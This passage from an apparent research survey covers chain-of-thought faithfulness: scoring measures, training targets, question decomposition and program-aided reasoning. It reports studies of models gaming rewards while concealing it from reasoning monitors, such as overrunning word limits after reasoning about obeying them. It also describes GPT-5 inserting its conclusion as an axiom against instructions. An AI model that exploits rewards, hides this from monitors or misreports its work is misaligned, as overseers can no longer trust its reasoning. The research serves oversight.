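The simulator reward in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* is less exposed to leakage because the simulator predicts the answer to a changed question. If the change removes a cue, the reasoning can still leak the answer by stating what the model would have answered without the cue, but this is information a reader wants.

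### Blaming every cue

If training rewards only disclosure, a model can learn to claim that every cue influenced it. This happened to some extent in Turpin and colleagues' experiment, where the model disclosed an influence on almost every prompt with a cue after flawed reinforcement learning. Hase and Potts's G-mean penalizes this behavior by giving a score of zero to a model that claims every cue influenced it.

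Scoring by ordinary accuracy would encourage the opposite mistake of never admitting a cue's influence. The cues held out for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to about 16% of MMLU questions, so a model that did this would be right about 84% of the time.

A model with a high G-mean can still make many false admissions when influence is rare. Suppose a cue changes 160 of 1,000 answers, and a model has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its G-mean is about 85%. It admits influence in 144 of the 160 cases where the cue changed the answer, but also in 168 of the 840 where it didn't, so more than half of its admissions are false. Studies of disclosure should therefore report the share of admissions that are true along with the G-mean.

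### Scores that mislead before any training

Some measures are unreliable even on models that never trained on them. Jia and colleagues tested two measures that use the KL divergence:

- KL-Nec = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)) measures how much the answer probabilities change when the answer loses access to the reasoning. It should be high in a faithful model.
- KL-DE = KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)) measures the change when the answer loses access to the prompt. It should be low.

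KL-Nec unexpectedly ranked Qwen3-8B below DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, even though the DeepSeek model disclosed hints less often. The difference was statistically significant. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer and was especially unreliable when the model was nearly certain. Training tends to make models more certain, so KL-DE could change for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

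Jia and colleagues prefer measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. These measures varied more smoothly with certainty and ranked the two models in the same order as disclosure did. But a model can disclose more hints while relying less on its reasoning. With only two models, it's hard to say whether KL-Nec was wrong or measured something else.

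A different problem with truncation scores is that they can track accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) studied the most extreme truncation, which removes all the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues had used this test to compare models of different sizes, treating a higher share of unchanged answers as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham and colleagues noticed that weak models often favour one letter, such as A, whatever the question, and this preference alone can keep their answers the same when the reasoning is removed.

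To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. If 60% of answers stay the same without reasoning and 80% of letters stay the same after shuffling, the corrected score is 0.75. Across three model families, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the original. More accurate models scored as less faithful, perhaps just because they could answer more questions without reasoning. If such a score became a training target, a model could improve it by getting worse at answering without reasoning.

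In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared several automatic scores with human judgements of individual responses. They used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen unfaithful response as less faithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table covers 633 responses from two open models.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
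|---|---|---|---|
| Score based on removing one step at a time | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Calling every wrong answer unfaithful | 0.696 | not applicable | not applicable |

The step-removal score did worse than chance, especially on correct answers, where it rated rationalizations as more faithful than real reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover when a step is missing. A rationalization may be so closely tied to one answer that removing any part of it weakens that answer.

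This is a serious problem for methods that reward a model when deleting a reasoning step changes its answer, such as the one Basu and Chakraborty proposed, because they might favour rationalizations. Some of the evidence comes from human annotators, who can't see inside the model either, but the score was also misleading on responses that the researchers labelled by testing whether a hint had changed the answer.

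A faithfulness score may be a flawed training target even if it is unrelated to accuracy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between its unfaithfulness scores and correctness, but its score for the answer rose with the model's uncertainty in every model and dataset tested.

### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training on one faithfulness score improves others. It distinguishes contextual faithfulness, measured by changing the prompt or the reasoning, from parametric faithfulness, measured by changing the model itself. A parametric test makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

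For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring reasoning or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring. Finally, they scored the trained model with the other measures. They did this for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

The two kinds of faithfulness mostly improved together. Training on a contextual score raised parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases, and training on parametric faithfulness raised contextual scores in 47 of 55. But the gains were small. On OpenBookQA, the most successful contextual target raised the parametric score by an average of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

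The clearest conflict was between two contextual scores. One rewards a model for changing its answer when the reasoning contains a mistake, and the other rewards it for keeping its answer when the reasoning is paraphrased. Training on the first lowered the second in 8 of 12 cases. A model can evidently become more sensitive to every change in its reasoning, including changes that should make no difference.

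Merging models also improved one faithfulness score while worsening another. The researchers merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on truncation and the other on replacing the reasoning with meaningless symbols. On OpenBookQA, the merged model's truncation score roughly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.38, but its paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal value of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. Reporting only the truncation score would have hidden the worse paraphrasing result.

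Sun and colleagues recommend parametric faithfulness as the more reliable training target. Their results support this only in the sense that gains from training on it carry over most consistently to other scores. They describe all the scores as proxies and do not claim to have validated any of them.

### Should developers reward the reasoning at all?

Some developers, including OpenAI, try to avoid the problem by hiding the reasoning from graders, the programs or models that score responses during training. They mainly worry that a model will learn to make its reasoning look good. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. If the reasoning has no effect on the reward, training is less likely to teach the model to disguise it.

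Researchers who reward faithfulness can reply that reasoning also deteriorates when nobody rewards it. Yu and colleagues' outcome rewards often left reasoning that the model didn't use. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, provide stronger evidence on concealment. They trained three models of 20 to 120 billion parameters with rewards that depended only on the output but favoured something other than what the prompt asked for:

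- **Length.** The prompt sets a word limit, but the model earns reward for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model should score two equally good responses equally, but it earns more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini.
- **Code.** The model should write a correct program, but it earns reward only if the program passes some tests and fails others.

The models learned to exploit the reward in 59% to 100% of responses, depending on the task. A monitor that read the prompt and the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases on average. In the length task, a model could write three times the permitted number of words after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. Nothing in the reward encouraged this concealment. The title's claim that monitorability degrades is a little strong, since the results mostly show it staying low as the models learned to exploit the reward.

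Yan and Hewitt's remedy leaves the reasoning out of the reward. They collect responses with high and low rewards during training and have a language model infer what earns a high reward. They then add its description to the prompt, which teaches the model being trained to discuss it. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Unlike training on known cues, the method doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the model will exploit the reward.

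Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when rewarding the reasoning is safe. They ask whether a reward on the reasoning is aligned with the task reward, independent of it, or in conflict with it. The methods already described suggest examples of each:

| Relationship | Example | Easiest way to earn both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Rewarding useful steps on a problem too hard to solve without them | Work the problem out in writing |
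| Independent | Rewarding disclosure of a cue when the task reward depends only on the answer | Choose the rewarded answer and disclose the cue |
| In conflict | Penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating when cheating earns the task reward | Cheat and hide it |

According to Yan and Hewitt, Kaufmann and colleagues found that reasoning can become obfuscated when the reward on the reasoning conflicts with the task reward. This narrows the disagreement, because Baker and colleagues' finding is a reason not to penalize a model for revealing what the task reward encourages, but not an equally strong reason to avoid every reward on the reasoning.

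Developers have to know what the task reward encourages before they can classify the two rewards as aligned or in conflict. They may not know that the tests for a programming task are flawed, and so could mistake conflicting rewards for aligned ones. Hiding the reasoning from graders is therefore a sensible default for large training runs with many imperfect tasks. Rewarding the reasoning is easier to justify on tasks where a program can check the answer completely.

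### Which safeguards help

The most common safeguard is to test the model with a measure that was not used in training. *LIFT* (2025), for example, trains on edited reasoning steps but also tests the model by truncating its reasoning.

A held-out measure is much less useful if it shares a weakness with the training target. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal reasoning. Before training, a diagnostic score meant to detect reward exploitation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, almost every response scored near 0.99 and nearly all were wrong, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. It had relied on some of the same surface features as the reward. A second diagnostic, based on citation structure, was more independent but too weak to be useful.

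A model that gets worse at answering without reasoning would score better both when its reasoning is truncated and when it is replaced with meaningless symbols, so these two tests are too similar to catch the problem. A better pair would reward opposite behaviour, such as changing the answer after a real mistake is added to the reasoning and keeping it after the reasoning is paraphrased. Similarly, tests of whether a model discloses the cues that influenced it can include both cues that changed the answer and cues that didn't, with some of kinds the model never saw in training.

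Yu and colleagues compare a reasoning model with one trained to answer without reasoning. This comparison is also hard to game, because it doesn't score the reasoning. But it only shows whether reasoning helps on a task, not whether a particular answer came from the reasoning.

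## Splitting a question into subquestions answered separately

In question decomposition, a model breaks a question into simpler subquestions and answers each one without access to the original prompt. A cue in that prompt can influence those answers only if it gets into the subquestions. The method doesn't need a faithfulness score, which a model can game because it writes the text that determines the score.

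Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this approach in 2023 under the name factored decomposition. They prompted the model with instructions and 14 solved examples but did not train it further.

### The three stages

One sample question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The correct answer is (A), yes. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is (B), no. The table shows what the model reads and writes at each point, apart from the instructions and examples.

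| Stage | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Write subquestions | The question, the options and the user's suggestion | When did The Shins form? When did Paramore form? |
| Answer the first | When did The Shins form? | 1996 |
| Answer the second | When did Paramore form? | 2004 |
| Combine | The question, the options, the suggestion and both subanswers | (A) |

The first two stages can repeat. Some subquestions refer to another's answer, as in "Who sings for Paramore?" followed by "When was that person born?" The model first answers the subquestions that stand alone, then puts those answers into the remaining ones. It continues until it signals that it has enough information.

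The suggestion can't affect the date the model gives for Paramore, because the prompt for that subquestion doesn't include the user's belief about which band came first. The original prompt can still influence the final answer directly, however, because the last stage includes the original question again.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with decomposition in a single context, where the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in one continuous response, with the original prompt still available. It could therefore misdate Paramore to 1994 to fit the user's suggestion, and the rest of its reasoning would look sound.

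### Results on 1,200 questions

The experiment used 300 questions from each of four sets: HotpotQA (only its yes-or-no questions), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncated reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
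| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when "(A)" is correct in every example | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| **Average change from the two cues** | **−11.3** | **−16.0** | **−3.6** |

Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness but was the least accurate of the three methods. With solved examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain of thought's gain in accuracy. On OpenBookQA, it did worse than answering without reasoning (85.7% against 88.0%). With a wrong suggestion, however, it was more accurate than chain of thought, at about 73% against 65% (calculated by subtracting the losses from the normal scores).

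Single-context decomposition did worse than chain of thought on the cue tests, and a wrong suggestion reduced its accuracy more than it reduced the accuracy of answering without reasoning. Yet corrupting its reasoning changed the answer three times as often as corrupting a chain of thought did. Both results can hold because the suggestion may bias the subanswers, and a final answer that relies more on them will then pick up more of the bias.

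Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate single-context decomposition as more faithful than chain of thought, because they average all the scores with equal weight. That average is not very meaningful, since a gain in reliance can cancel out a greater susceptibility to cues. Comparing the two kinds of decomposition is more useful. Both use subquestions, but the loss is 29.1 points with a single context and 9.2 with separate contexts, which suggests that separating the contexts provides the protection.

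The corruption scores also need to be interpreted with caution. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. Even with factored decomposition, the model changed its answer only about half that often. Part of factored decomposition's advantage over chain of thought may come from the format. A decomposition can consist of just two dates, which leaves the model little other information to use when one is wrong.

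These results all come from one model in 2023, and nearly all the improvement on cues comes from one kind of cue. The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain on the other cue to noise. No one seems to have published a replication on a current reasoning model.

### When the subquestions leave out too much

Separate contexts also keep out information that the model needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and repeated them. This probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

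Factored decomposition also appeared to make models less influenced by users' beliefs. In a separate test, users described their beliefs and then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. Models disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought. A model unaffected by those beliefs should disagree about 50% of the time.

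Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count this as greater faithfulness, for two reasons. The model openly discussed the user's beliefs in its reasoning, so there was no hidden influence to remove. And it probably agreed with the user less often because its subquestions left out the user's views, not because it was trying to be impartial.

### How bias can still enter

The remaining 9.2-point loss shows that factored decomposition does not completely stop a suggestion from affecting the answer. The suggestion could get through in several ways, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss arises at each stage.

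The model reads the suggestion before it writes the subquestions, so the suggestion can influence which ones it writes. The question about the two bands leaves little room for this, since the answer depends on two dates. A loan decision leaves much more. A model biased toward rejecting an applicant could write subquestions about debts and missed payments but none about savings. Every subanswer would be true, and a reader would have to notice that the question about savings was missing.

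The wording of a subquestion can carry a mistake into the separate context. "How many years before The Shins did Paramore form?" would pass on the user's false assumption that Paramore formed first. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in systems where one model, the orchestrator, divides up a task and sends the parts to copies of itself that can search the web. One orchestrator, asked for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a book, assumed it was a film and told the other copy to look for a film. The details that orchestrators added were often wrong when the questions concerned events after the model's training data ended.

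The model can also disregard the subanswers when it combines them. In another of Stojanovska and colleagues' examples, the search returned 2016 as the publication year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator put the year at 2022 and concluded that the other copy was wrong.

These errors came from the models' own assumptions, not from a user's pressure toward an answer. The study measured accuracy, not faithfulness, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and two open models. On older facts, a single model with web search and a system that had to delegate both averaged 77% accuracy. On recent facts, the single model scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. Separate contexts therefore reduced accuracy most when the orchestrator had the least information about the subject of its questions.

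### Following a wrong subanswer

A model that combines subanswers can also trust them too much. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question with supporting evidence, then compared its answers with and without a message from another model. The model could answer correctly from the evidence alone in 2,667 cases, but the message led it to a wrong answer in 297 of them (11.1%). The rate reached 32% for one pairing of model and benchmark. In 77 of 82 harmful cases they examined, the model had adopted the message's wrong answer.

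They then kept the evidence the same and reversed the message's conclusion. Making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, and correcting a wrong one raised it. This works much like a corruption test, so the models would score well for reliance, but they relied on the message when their own evidence was better. Telling the models to put the evidence first did not help.

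Gong and colleagues used messages that proposed a complete answer, so the rates may not apply to subanswers such as a date. The same trade-off should still arise, because a combining step that always relies on the subanswers will also rely on the wrong ones. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so discarding every message does not solve the problem.

As with the crayon problem, a stricter test would count only the answer that the edit implies. If the date for Paramore changes from 2004 to 1990, the answer should change to no. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) proposes such a test for intermediate structures like checklists, where each edit implies one new correct decision and the original input stays the same.

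Other research on groups of models uses the word "faithfulness" differently. The faithfulness score in Shin's *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), like the score in *GRACE*, measures only whether the evidence supports each claim. Shin reports that this score fell by 43% under one form of debate between copies of a model, while the debate kept 88% of the original accuracy.

### Selection-inference

An earlier method separates contexts within each reasoning step. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, start with a question and a set of facts that contains everything needed to answer it. For example, the question might be what Emily is afraid of, and the facts might include that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice. Each step has two parts:

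1. **Selection.** The model reads the question and all the facts, then selects the relevant ones. Here it selects the two facts about Emily and wolves.
2. **Inference.** The model reads only the selected facts and writes what follows from them, which is that Emily is afraid of mice.

If Cₜ is the set of facts at step t and fₜ is the new conclusion, the next step starts from:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}

The last conclusion is the answer. The input to the inference part never includes the question, so the model can't write a conclusion just because it fits an answer the model was already likely to give. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model prompted this way scored almost three times as high as when it answered directly, and almost twice as high as with chain of thought.

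In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) replaced the prompts with separately trained models. The selector learns to output only sentence labels, such as "sent 3", which a program replaces with the corresponding sentences, so the selector can't invent facts. The inference model learns from single steps of reference proofs. A third model, the halter, decides after each step whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. For multiple-choice questions, it then picks the option closest to that conclusion, without the question in its input. If the halter never finds a conclusion sufficient, the system answers "Unknown". A fourth model scores unfinished chains of reasoning so that the system can continue the best ones.

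They never trained the complete system on final answers, so no outcome reward could strengthen a shortcut.

| Method | Formal logic | School science, relevant facts only | School science, with irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes a proof, then the answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| One model writes a proof, the halter answers, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| Selection-inference, halter and search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% |

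Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the halter and the search, since the second row has both and scores nearly as high as the third. Separating selection from inference mattered more for the quality of the reasoning than for accuracy. With irrelevant facts added, the method in the second row made up facts on 40% of the science problems, while selection-inference did so on about 1% or less.

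### Testing selection-inference with the wrong facts

To check whether the answers depended on the reasoning, Creswell and Shanahan gave the systems facts from an unrelated science problem. Selection-inference was then right 9.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% and 23.0% for two systems that could use the question when answering. Creswell and Shanahan think the higher scores suggest that those two systems were bypassing the facts, though they say chance played a part. Chance could explain most of the difference, because guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time and only selection-inference could answer "Unknown" instead of guessing.

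The logic problems provide better evidence. When given the rules but not the facts, the model that wrote a proof and then an answer was 61.2% accurate. Adding the facts raised its accuracy by only 4.3 points, so it had evidently learned to answer largely without them. With selection-inference, adding the facts raised accuracy by 48.8 points.

None of these tests included a biasing cue, such as a user's suggested answer. The selector reads the question, so it could still choose facts that favour an answer suggested there. The method also requires someone to supply the facts in advance, which is rarely possible outside a benchmark.

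### Training models to decompose questions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that training could reduce the accuracy that models lose when they use factored decomposition. Researchers have since trained many models to decompose problems, mostly to improve the models' accuracy or help them handle longer tasks.

Some of this work trains one model to write the subquestions and has another answer them. In *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models improve Complex Reasoning* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter model is trained first on example subproblems and then by reinforcement learning alongside the model that solves them. *Divide-or-Conquer?* (2024) gives a reason to keep the two jobs separate, since a model fine-tuned to write subquestions scored 22.36 points lower than the untuned version when solving GSM8K problems.

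A separate solver model can still pick up cues if it reads the original question. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the solver gets the subquestions and the full question together. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewards a model for writing subquestions and reaching the right answer, but the model does everything in one response, which is the arrangement that did worst with a wrong suggestion in 2023.

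Recursive language models are closer to factored decomposition. A model solves part of a problem in a fresh context. It returns only the answer to the original context, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes. The main advantage is that no single context has to hold all the work. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion can exponentially reduce the context a problem requires. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B did better on benchmarks after it was fine-tuned on examples of a much larger model working this way.

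Small models need training to delegate well. In *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) let models delegate work to fresh contexts while solving competition mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B scored 37.1% working alone and 16.2% when it could delegate, even though delegation allowed it up to seven times as much text. They trained it first on successful examples from stronger models and then by reinforcement learning, and report that this closed the gap.

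This training doesn't ensure that the final answer depends on the delegated work. Li and colleagues kept an example if the model had delegated at least once and answered correctly, whether or not the delegation had helped. The reinforcement learning used an outcome reward, so a model could delegate a subproblem, ignore the result and still receive full reward. The fresh contexts may also protect less against a cue than those in factored decomposition, because the model can delegate the whole problem and include the cue in the task it delegates.

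## Reasoning carried out by a program or a logic solver

In factored decomposition, the model answers subquestions without seeing the original prompt, but it reads that prompt again when it combines the subanswers. Another method avoids this by having the model write its reasoning as code or formal logic, from which a Python interpreter or logic solver computes the answer. The interpreter or solver never receives the question, so it can't copy an answer from a user's hint.

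### From a word problem to a program

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) uses a word problem to compare several ways of prompting a model. Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and Rob takes 2 hours. How many minutes does Royce take? With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model mixed hours with minutes, made an arithmetic mistake, and answered 120.

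Their own method has two stages:

1. **Translation.** The model reads the question and writes a program. Comments in the program list the subquestions, note which ones depend on others, and cite the words in the question that support each line.
2. **Problem solving.** An interpreter runs the program.

Without its comments, the program for this problem was:

```
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
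answer = minutes_royce
```

Python returns 280, which is correct.

### What the early systems left to the machine

Four teams published versions of this idea between November 2022 and May 2023. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Python for word problems and for puzzles about objects and dates. In one counting question, the model picks out the vegetables from a list that also includes chairs and fridges, and Python adds up the quantities. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also used programs to do the calculations in mathematical and financial questions, and reports an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought.

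Those two teams mainly wanted better accuracy. Lyu and colleagues wanted explanations that show where an answer came from, and they used a wider range of solvers. These included a planner that turned goals into steps for a household robot, and a small rule engine that worked out family relationships using rules such as "the son of someone's daughter is their grandson."

In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), the language model only describes the problem, and a logic solver finds the reasoning. This leaves even more to the machine than having the model write a procedure for solving the problem.

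| Kind of problem | What the model writes | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from stated rules | Facts, rules and a query | Applies the rules until it can settle the query |
| First-order logic (statements with "all" and "some") | Premises and a conclusion | Tries to prove the conclusion |
| Puzzles such as the order of books on a shelf | Variables, possible values and constraints | Searches for values that meet every constraint |
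| Analytical reasoning, as in law school admission tests | Constraints and a query | Checks which statements can hold together |

Pan and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought on five datasets, with larger gains on problems that needed more steps. If the solver returned an error, the model could revise its translation. This helps when a translation doesn't run, but a translation that runs and has the wrong meaning produces no error.

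### Accuracy by type of task

The table compares chain of thought with programs. Both studies used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.

| Task | Study | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Gao and colleagues | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| The same problems with larger numbers | Gao and colleagues | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Counting objects | Gao and colleagues | 73.0% | 96.7% |
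| Working out dates | Lyu and colleagues | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relationships | Lyu and colleagues | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| Robot plans | Lyu and colleagues | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA) | Lyu and colleagues | 72.5% | 63.0% |

Programs helped most when the calculation was the hard part. Gao and colleagues compared the model's chains of thought on 25 problems, each with and without large numbers, and found them nearly identical in 16. The model had usually understood the problem and then failed at the arithmetic. Current models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller today.

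StrategyQA is the exception. Many of its questions are hard because they require obscure knowledge, which a solver can't supply. Codex was also trained on little Datalog, the logic language it had to use for these questions, and 29% of the errors that Lyu and colleagues examined were syntax errors.

Another test removed the solver, so Codex wrote the same kind of program but had to predict the result itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relationships. It rose by 2.9 points on robot plans, where each action in the answer corresponds directly to part of the program.

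The GSM8K result suggests that Codex's programs were not rationalizations of answers it already had. Without the interpreter, Codex was right only about 21.5% of the time, barely more than the 19.6% it scored with no reasoning at all. If it couldn't produce the answer after writing the program, it probably couldn't have produced it beforehand and built the program around it. But this argument applies only to answers the model has to find for itself. When a user suggests an answer, the model can aim for it without calculating anything.

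### What the guarantee covers

Let C be the program, A the answer and E the interpreter. Then:

A = E(C)

The program determines the answer without the prompt, so it fully meets two of Jia and colleagues' requirements, sufficiency and completeness. It also meets the third, necessity, in every line that affects the output, while none of the training methods can guarantee that the requirements are met to this extent.

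The guarantee applies only to the code, because the interpreter ignores the comments. In the main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code. Removing all the comments made little difference to accuracy on GSM8K, dates and robot plans, but lowered it considerably on questions about family relationships. A reader who can't program would rely on the comments, which have no guaranteed connection to the answer.

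The guarantee also requires the solver's output to be the final answer. In Logic-LM, a language model sometimes has to translate that output back into ordinary language, and it could change the result in doing so.

Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover the translation, a stage that Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is "still opaque". Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful as long as the formulation is correct, but this combines two separate claims. The solver's result always follows from the formulation, even a bad one. Whether that result answers the original question depends on the translation, which a language model wrote with access to the whole prompt.

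### Three programs that return 240

Suppose a user adds to the shingling problem that the answer is probably 240. A model that has settled on 240 could justify it in several ways:

| Change to the program | Why Python returns 240 |
|---|---|
| `answer = 240` | The answer is a hard-coded constant |
| `minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2` | The program leaves out the extra 40 minutes |
| `minutes_rob = 100` | Rob's time is wrong, and 100 × 2 + 40 = 240 |

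All three programs fully determine the answer. The last two would even do well on a corruption test, since changing a number in them would change the result. The lookup tables that models wrote in the code-repair experiment are larger versions of the first program.

A careful reader could catch these changes because the question gives the correct figures. Catching them is much harder when the program's inputs are judgements. *MuSR* (2023) includes questions about how to divide people between two tasks. In one test, the model had to write a program that scores each person's skill and each pair's teamwork, then adds up the scores for each option.

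In a hypothetical case, option A totals 8 and option B totals 7, with a teamwork score of 2 for one pair in option B. If a user favours option B, the model can raise that score to 4 so that option B wins 9 to 8. The addition is correct, and the story contains no official score to check the change against. The model has a similar opportunity when it supplies facts from memory. When Codex had to decide whether an apple sinks in water, it supplied the densities itself, and the solver only compared them.

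Lyu and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy and reasoning quality. They did not test whether a biasing cue changed the program, so they don't show how much this method would reduce the biased reasoning rate.

### How often translations are wrong

Lyu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check programs that had led to correct answers. The workers judged more than 90% of the programs fully correct for word problems, robot plans and sports questions, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by chance. In one case, Codex correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

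All of the workers' complaints about the family-relationship questions were unfounded, as were 41.7% of those about the date questions. On StrategyQA only 8.3% were unfounded, so most of the problems they reported there were real.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether stronger models translate faithfully. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write the premises as axioms in Lean and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean can check that a proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English. The models also reported the final answer themselves, so Lean checked the proof without determining the answer.

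In some conditions, the researchers told the model which answer to prove, and ran every problem in both directions. If the translation is faithful, at most one direction should succeed. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, both directions succeeded on no more than four of about 200 problems after the researchers excluded faulty ones. The models usually reported failure when they had no valid proof. This is reassuring, but the instructions explicitly allowed them to report failure, and a user who suggests an answer normally doesn't mention that option.

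The researchers also split the work into two stages, with one call to translate the problem and another to prove the conclusion without changing the axioms. GPT-5 broke this rule and added axioms 107 times in 909 attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 105 of these cases and found that in 59 of them, GPT-5 had stated the conclusion as an axiom, which is the logical equivalent of hard-coding `answer = 240` in a program. GPT-5 tended to do this after failing to find a proof. The second stage had to rewrite the whole file, so only the instructions protected the axioms. Software that reinserted the original axioms would have blocked this particular trick.

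DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but some of its original translations were unfaithful. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further premise connecting the two. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

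GPT-5 translated the same premise faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", even though Lean had accepted its proof.

Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition. The language model that judged the translations missed what DeepSeek-R1 did, even though it is closer to post-hoc rationalization, because DeepSeek-R1 chose a reading of the premise that made the conclusion follow. Kim and colleagues say that correct answers may also rest on unfaithful translations that went undetected, so their counts don't reliably estimate how often translations are unfaithful.

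### Checking ordinary reasoning with logic

Many questions don't fit neatly into a program. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, let the model reason and answer in ordinary language, then check the reasoning with a logic solver. For each step, the system does the following:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If this repeatedly fails, the step is "untranslatable".
2. The solver checks whether the formula contradicts what the system has already accepted.
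3. If not, the solver checks whether the formula follows from what the system has already accepted.
4. If it doesn't follow, a language model looks for premises in the source text or common sense that would support it. If they don't, the step is "ungrounded".

One example concerns Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The reasoning includes the step that he is at most 18 in 2023. The system supplies a commonsense premise to support this:

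age in a given year ≤ that year − birth year

The solver then confirms the step, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, a step that said "at most 15" would be ungrounded. They say it would contradict the premise, but a person who is at most 18 could also be at most 15. The system would reject that step either way.

The table shows results for reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

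| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Accuracy when it passed | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

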